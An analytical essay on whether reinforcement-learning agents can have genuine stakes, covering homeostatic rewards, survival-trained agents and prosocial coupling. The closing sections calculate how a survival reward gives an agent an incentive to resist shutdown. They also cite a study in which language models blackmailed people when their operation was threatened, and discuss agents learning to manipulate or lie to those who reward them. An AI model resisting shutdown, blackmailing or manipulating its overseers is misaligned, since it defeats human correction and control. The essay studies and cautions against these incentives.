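Animals have something at stake even though they didn't choose their rewards, so a reward from outside doesn't by itself leave an agent with nothing at stake. Squirrels, for example, like nuts because natural selection favoured those that did. Taha reports that, at a 2023 event in Toronto, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas made the related point that someone who enjoys pizza can't simply decide to dislike it.

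Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives, though they allow that future systems might be different. A critic could reply that evolution programmed people's objectives too. This is a strong objection to any argument that depends on who set an agent's objectives, and it also applies to Rafiee and Sutton's complaint that reward functions are "externally defined".

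Enactivists can answer that a drive's present role matters more than its origin. Evolution shaped hunger, but hunger now helps keep an individual squirrel alive. The fitness assistant's reward doesn't help keep the assistant running, and wouldn't even if the assistant had written the reward itself.

The answer works well for hunger but badly for reproduction. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, so reversing their drive to spawn would probably lengthen their lives. By the reversal test, a salmon has no stake in spawning, and a bird that risks its life for its chicks has no stake in whether they survive. The conclusion about the bird, at least, is hard to believe. *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) presents an account of agency based on biological autonomy and lists the account's relation to evolution among the challenges it faces.

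One possible reply is that a being with a life to maintain can come to care about other things too, as the doctor does about patients. Precariousness would then explain how a being can have any stakes at all, but not everything it has a stake in. The objection from evolution would still show that a stake can originate outside the being and needn't serve survival, but it wouldn't show that the fitness assistant has a life to maintain, as the bird and the doctor do.

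### Agency from a history of learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning is enough to make a system an agent, even if it isn't alive. He starts from the idea that a thing's history can set standards for how it should work. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning. Training can create standards in a similar way, because it keeps features that had the right effects and changes those that didn't.

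A heart isn't an agent, however, so something more is necessary. Butlin proposes that an entity is an agent if it meets two conditions:

- It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
- The process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it takes account of how an output changes later inputs and so helps to bring better feedback over a whole episode.

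Butlin compares two neural networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from examples with the correct labels. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it couldn't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. DQN learned to play Atari games with only changes in the score as feedback. It could learn to value a move that scored nothing at the time but led to a position where points were available. Butlin concludes that, of the two, only DQN was an agent.

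On this account, whether a system is an agent depends largely on how it learned, so one system can be an agent while another with the same behaviour is not. A network that learned to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples wouldn't be an agent, because its training didn't depend on where the moves led. DQN would remain an agent even if engineers permanently stopped its learning, because its past learning would still explain its actions. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems which use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something one could reasonably call acting for reasons. This probably applies to Silver and Sutton's planning agents.

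Butlin's account is persuasive about agency in this minimal sense, because it identifies a real difference between the two networks and answers the complaint that an artificial system's goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. But a system can fail to meet a standard without losing anything that is good for it. When a weak heart fails by its own standard, the person suffers, not the heart. If DQN had trained on the negative of the score, it would have become an agent with the goal of losing, and Butlin's conditions would fit it equally well. He doesn't claim that meeting these conditions gives a system something to lose. He sets aside theories that focus on living things, and says that his "goals" are not what a person has in mind when acting.

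### Whether the reward could be felt

Feelings might give an agent something at stake even if its existence is not precarious. In the slides for a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin responds to the claim that conscious experiences that feel good or bad require interests that only living, self-maintaining systems have. He notes that animals have good and bad feelings about events outside their bodies, including reproduction. A non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind those feelings. If conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system, the non-living system could have the feelings too.

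Enactivists would reject the last premise, since they hold that experience depends on a living body and its interactions with the world. The dispute is unsettled, so the possibility remains open. If a system could suffer, its suffering would be bad for it whether or not it had to maintain itself.

Even so, the reward signal is unlikely to give an agent such a feeling. Butlin describes a simple network that takes an input and produces an output. The training program then uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. Because the reward arrives after the network has processed the input, the reward can't have made the network feel good or bad about that input.

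In some other designs, an agent could more plausibly have something at stake. Some networks receive their earlier rewards as input and can use them to choose what to do next. Butlin also considers AlphaGo's value network, which rates possible future positions and so affects which moves the program makes. It does this in matches as well as in training, even though the program receives no reward during matches. He regards many such internal evaluations as candidates for good or bad experience if the system is conscious, and sees no reason to think that reinforcement learning must still be under way.

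An agent that planned with a world model, as Silver and Sutton propose, would make many such evaluations whether its reward came from a heart-rate monitor or from an expert's ratings. If the agent felt anything, its internal design, rather than the grounding of its reward, would explain why.

### Intelligence without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan argue that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body. They define intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience, and argue that a purely digital agent could have all four. They respond to some theories that root intelligence in the drive to survive by arguing that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could require as much intelligence.

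They may well be right about intelligence, and the mathematical results of 2026 support them. But they say that an "uncaring" algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively, so intelligence and stakes are separate matters. The enactive argument relies only on that distinction here. Treating survival as one goal among others also misses Jonas's point that an organism must maintain itself to keep existing, whereas a chess player can stop trying to win and still exist.

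Their argument counts against the idea that only biological systems could be precarious. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way for a system to exist through its own activity, and a digital system might do so by other means. The agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine doesn't, because its existence doesn't depend on what it does. It has to make a certain amount of money online in a fixed time, by selling software and fixing other people's code, and its earnings would be a grounded reward. In a footnote, however, they assume that computing power and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs almost nothing, so it could fail to earn anything and keep running. If it had to pay for its own computing, the same failure would shut it down.

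## Rewards tied to the agent's own upkeep

An agent earns a homeostatic reward by bringing its internal variables closer to the levels it needs. A robot, for example, needs to keep its battery charged because it stops when the battery runs flat. Similarly, if an online agent had to pay for its own computing, a reward based on its bank balance would track something it needed. This makes homeostatic reward the closest candidate for a grounded reward that is also the agent's own. Curiosity-type rewards also come from inside the agent, but they are given for learning something new rather than for staying in working order.

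### Drive and its reduction

The idea comes from the study of animals. Homeostasis is the regulation of body temperature, blood sugar and similar variables. Theories of homeostasis explain why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning explains the learning but takes the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined the two by defining reward as a reduction in need.

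They measure need by a quantity called drive, the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels of the internal variables, and the asterisks mark their set points, or ideal levels. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises. When both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which drive falls:

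r = D before the action − D after it

Suppose a delivery robot has set points of 80% charge and 40°C, and its designers count 10 percentage points of charge as one unit and 5°C as one unit. At 50% charge and 60°C, the robot is 3 units short of charge and 4 units too hot, so with n and m at 2 its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Cooling down in the shade would leave only the shortage of charge, for a drive of 3 and a reward of 2. Charging while hot would leave a drive of 4 and a reward of only 1. If the robot does one and then the other, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the returns are:

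Cool first: 2 + (0.9 × 3) = 4.7

Charge first: 1 + (0.9 × 4) = 4.6

Without discounting, both orders would earn 5, because the total would depend only on where the robot started and finished. Even a detour through dangerous overheating would not lower the total. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with γ below 1, the policy with the highest return also has the smallest discounted total drive. They suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

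Charging past 80% would raise the robot's drive again and earn a negative reward. This is an advantage over the fitness assistant's step count, where more steps always earned more reward.

### What the model explained in animals

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and the model reproduces this when n is larger than m and both are above 1. With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the shortage. One unit of charge then gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5 when the robot is three units short, but only 1 when it is one unit short. The same curve makes an agent avoid risk. Starting from the set point, a sure loss of one unit adds 1 to drive, while a one-in-ten chance of losing ten units adds 10 on average. One need also reduces the reward for meeting another, as when the robot gained less from charging while it was hot. Hunger similarly inhibits sexual behaviour in animals.

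Older theories of drive had trouble explaining why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave only the cue, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation from normal temperature.

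Another experiment separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. Two groups of thirsty animals could peck a key for water, which went into the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The first group pecked more and more, then stopped as its thirst faded. The second never developed the habit of pecking, although the water would have relieved its thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain calculates reward from taste, which gives an early estimate of what food or water will do for the body.

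On this account, even an animal's reward depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes as if it contained energy. A robot could make the same kind of mistake by holding its battery gauge at 80% without charging. Tying reward to upkeep doesn't prevent reward tampering, but an agent that tampers with this reward may soon stop running.

The reviewers at eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that overeating and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a bonus for very tasty food, which makes the simulated agent settle above its set point. The bonus reproduces overeating, but only by introducing a reward unrelated to need. The theory's main successes are simulations of results that other researchers had already published, though it also makes new predictions, including a brief burst of extra effort when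 each lever press yields less food.

### Machines with vulnerable bodies

The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) proposed building machines around this principle in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They observed that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked "whose goals?" They argued that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, above its other goals.

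A robot can protect itself only if it can sense harm, and a metal robot has little harm to sense. Man and Damasio therefore suggested building robots from soft materials full of electronic sensors, so that a robot would register a cut in its skin as a threat to what lay beneath. They expected such a robot to develop an equivalent of feelings and to find its own ways of staying intact. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as saying that its basic goals would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". They also thought a robot doesn't need feelings while people keep it charged and repaired, so their plan requires people to leave some of that work to the robot.

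The proposal did not include a working machine, but researchers have since trained simpler agents on homeostatic rewards. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because they had to reach food. The method has also worked on a real robot. An earlier paper, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021), found that rewarding the change in drive worked better than the alternatives it tested.

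For a robot that also has a task to do, *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a cost for internal problems, such as low energy, strained motors or overheating, from the task reward. A number λ (lambda) sets the weight of that cost. The paper suggests that this may stop success at the task from compensating for severe internal damage. Guaranteeing that would take a hard limit, because with a fixed weight, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the cost, just as extra steps could make up for lost sleep in the fitness formula.

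### Priorities under survival pressure

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report the best test of whether an agent can discover its own priorities. They trained an agent in a grid world to pursue energy, achievement and safety in any proportion, then froze those skills. A second network took the agent's situation as input at each step and set the three proportions. Its reward was 1 for every step the agent survived and 0 when the run ended, with no instruction to put energy first when the battery was low.

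The network learned to shift priority among the three objectives as circumstances changed, and tended to keep a priority once it was set. The agent survived better than agents with fixed priorities and also outperformed hand-written rules. The arrangement closely resembles Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, with the agent's survival in place of the user's satisfaction. Liu and colleagues call the learned priorities "emotional preferences" but say they don't claim the agent feels anything.

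The result shows that a survival goal can organise lesser goals without further instructions. But the researchers supplied both the three objectives and the survival reward, so it doesn't show that an agent can find its goals by itself. Designers have just as much control in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, a 2025 study of an artificial agent modelled on desert lizards. The agent balanced its temperature against energy, hydration, security and mating more efficiently and stably than an agent that couldn't sense its internal state. The researchers also made a "cautious" version by ranking security above everything else.

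Agents in such experiments can also learn from runs that end in failure, whereas an animal can't learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal whose body temperature passes 45°C can never recover. They therefore tested whether an agent that starts with no knowledge would avoid extremes. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the set point, and on average the agents moved back to it. The furthest any agent strayed in 1,500 trials was 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin find this reassuring, but nothing in the simulation was fatal. If straying 50 units had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

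### What an artificial agent would maintain

Homeostatic reward does better than a fitness reward on one important test, which is whether reversing the reward's sign affects how long the agent can run. Reversal had no such effect on the fitness assistant, but a robot with a reversed homeostatic reward would learn to avoid its charger and soon run out of power. The robot's reward therefore has a role in its upkeep, as hunger does in an animal's.

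The designer still chooses the set points, and could choose 20% charge as easily as 80%. Evolution set an animal's set points, so an outside origin isn't a fatal objection. Whether the system needs the variable matters more. A robot with a real battery needs charge, but the lizard-like agent's program would run just as well if designers deleted its "hydration" variable.

Rafiee and Sutton left open whether an artificial agent would maintain its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. The battery is the easiest to measure but the weakest candidate, because running out of charge doesn't destroy a robot. Anyone can recharge and restart it, unlike an animal that has starved to death.

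Rewarding an agent for preserving its hardware is better, because a torn joint may be beyond repair. But if engineers can copy the software into a new body, everything the agent loses may be replaceable. An agent's learned skills are closer to what distinguishes it from other agents. A reward for keeping those skills would give the agent a reason to practise them, which the fitness assistant didn't have. But somebody would have to decide which skills counted, and saving a copy would protect them with less effort than practice.

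Yoshida and Man (2025) suggest a more promising answer in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They define an agent as vulnerable if a decline in its condition makes it less able to look after itself. By this definition, no single item on Rafiee and Sutton's list is enough. A robot would come closer to an organism if low charge kept it from repairing its joints, damaged joints kept it from reaching the charger, and lost skills made both jobs harder. It would come closer still if nobody else could restore it. Few people would want to buy such a robot, because it would have to give up spare parts, backups, and other features that make machines convenient.

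### The cost at the off switch

An agent with almost any goal has an indirect reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Man and Damasio cite. The less the goal depends on the agent, the weaker this reason is. If an agent's goal is to improve a user's fitness and a better assistant is ready to take over, shutting the agent down helps achieve that goal.

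An agent rewarded for its own survival has a direct reason, and no replacement can remove it. Under the reward that Liu and colleagues used, with γ at 0.9, the returns are:

Running indefinitely: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

Shutdown after five more steps: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1

The agent gains 5.9 by preventing that shutdown, whatever happens to anyone else.

Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing drive has a different effect, because it gives a robot at its set point no reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown simply ends the delivery robot's rewards, for a return of 0. If the robot is at its set point and keeps running, it will lose a unit of charge and then regain it, for a return of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, which is slightly worse than shutting down. If it is hot and short of charge, it expects a return of 4.7 from recovering, all of which it would lose by shutting down.

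Designers who wanted the robot to value its survival could score shutdown as a flat battery, which is 8 units from the set point and so gives a reward of −8. This would restore the robot's reason to stay on. The more closely a homeostatic reward matches an animal's stake in staying alive, the more strongly it encourages the agent to resist being switched off.

Indirect reasons for self-preservation may already be enough to cause harmful behavior. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which language models in simulated workplaces resorted to blackmail when their goals or continued operation were threatened. Those models had no homeostatic reward. The study makes adding a direct incentive harder to justify, though it doesn't show how much worse the behavior would become.

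### Whether vulnerable agents come to care

Man and Damasio knew that self-protecting robots might be dangerous. They proposed giving robots empathy through an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others, and reduced their rules for robots to "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Yoshida and Man's experiments are evidence against the more hopeful possibility that vulnerable agents would learn to care about one another without a built-in link.

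Their simplest experiment copies a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, who can do nothing but wait. Each agent's energy is high or low, and the run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row. An agent rewarded only for its own homeostasis rarely shared. Letting it observe the partner's energy made no difference. It shared reliably only when the researchers added the partner's drive to its own:

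D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

An agent with this combined drive handed out food indiscriminately if it could not see its partner's energy. If it could, it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

The pattern held when the agents had to carry food along a corridor and when two agents moved freely in an open field. In another version of the corridor task, the agent had to infer its partner's state from an outward expression, using what it had learned about its own expressions. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only perceived the partner's need, and up to about 2,800 when the partner's drive also counted as its own.

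The experiments are good evidence that seeing another's need doesn't by itself produce help, but they gave selfish agents little reason to cooperate. The reward included no penalty for the end of a run, so a well-fed agent lost little when its partner starved. In the open field, an injured agent depended on its partner for food. But each agent had only a 0.05% chance of injury per step, or about 5% over 100 steps, and with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, rewards much more than 100 steps away have little weight. Agents that regularly needed each other might learn to help out of self-interest, though they would stop helping once the need ended.

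If the built-in link gives the partner's drive a weight of 0.5, an agent would still relieve one unit of its own drive even if this added nearly two units to its partner's. And if the agent judges its partner's distress by outward expression, it can increase its reward by changing the expression without relieving the distress. Byrnes raised the same problem about signals of happiness. The agents in these experiments also shared a single way of expressing need, which robots and people do not.

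### Adapting to human society

Brennan, Lo and Zhao consider a different route, in which people's responses decide which agents get copied. In their model, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and each successful copy produces two new ones. If a share p of the copies chooses the task, the long-run growth per generation is:

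Growth = 2 × p^0.8 × (1 − p)^0.2

If each agent chooses the task action with probability p = 0.8, the population grows by about 21% per generation. At p = 0.5 it doesn't grow, and at p = 1 it dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. Any single copy would succeed more often by always choosing the task (80% of the time, against 68% for the mixture), but selection still favours the mixture. If people never reward the task action in some situation, selection favours agents that never take it there.

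Brennan and colleagues use "socialisation" to mean an agent learning these proportions from human rewards. They prove that an agent that counts its experiences will eventually match what people reward, and that later training can undo this. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary experience of each kind, then sees people reward good conduct 98 times in a row. If it chooses each action in proportion to its count, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. Ten sessions of training that reward only the task raise this to 10%, and 98 sessions raise it to 50%. An agent that forgets older experiences is even easier to corrupt.

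The paper clearly explains how dependence on people could shape an agent's conduct, but it is weak evidence that a vulnerable agent would come to care about people. The pressure acts on a population of copies, none of which needs to value its own survival or anyone else's. Apart from the proofs, the evidence comes from small neural networks, and Brennan and colleagues say it doesn't establish how deployed language models behave. They also stress that agents adapt to whatever their environment rewards, so an environment that rewards undetected lies would socialise them into lying. An agent with its own survival at stake would have an extra motive to manipulate the people who decide what to reward.

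Brennan and colleagues find that a built-in prohibition can work better than socialisation where a single violation could end a deployment, although a mistaken prohibition is harmful because experience can't correct it. Resisting shutdown seems a strong candidate for prohibition, since an agent that succeeded once might never give people another chance to teach it not to. The prohibition would have to override the survival reward completely, because an agent that weighed the two would break the rule whenever the survival reward was large enough.
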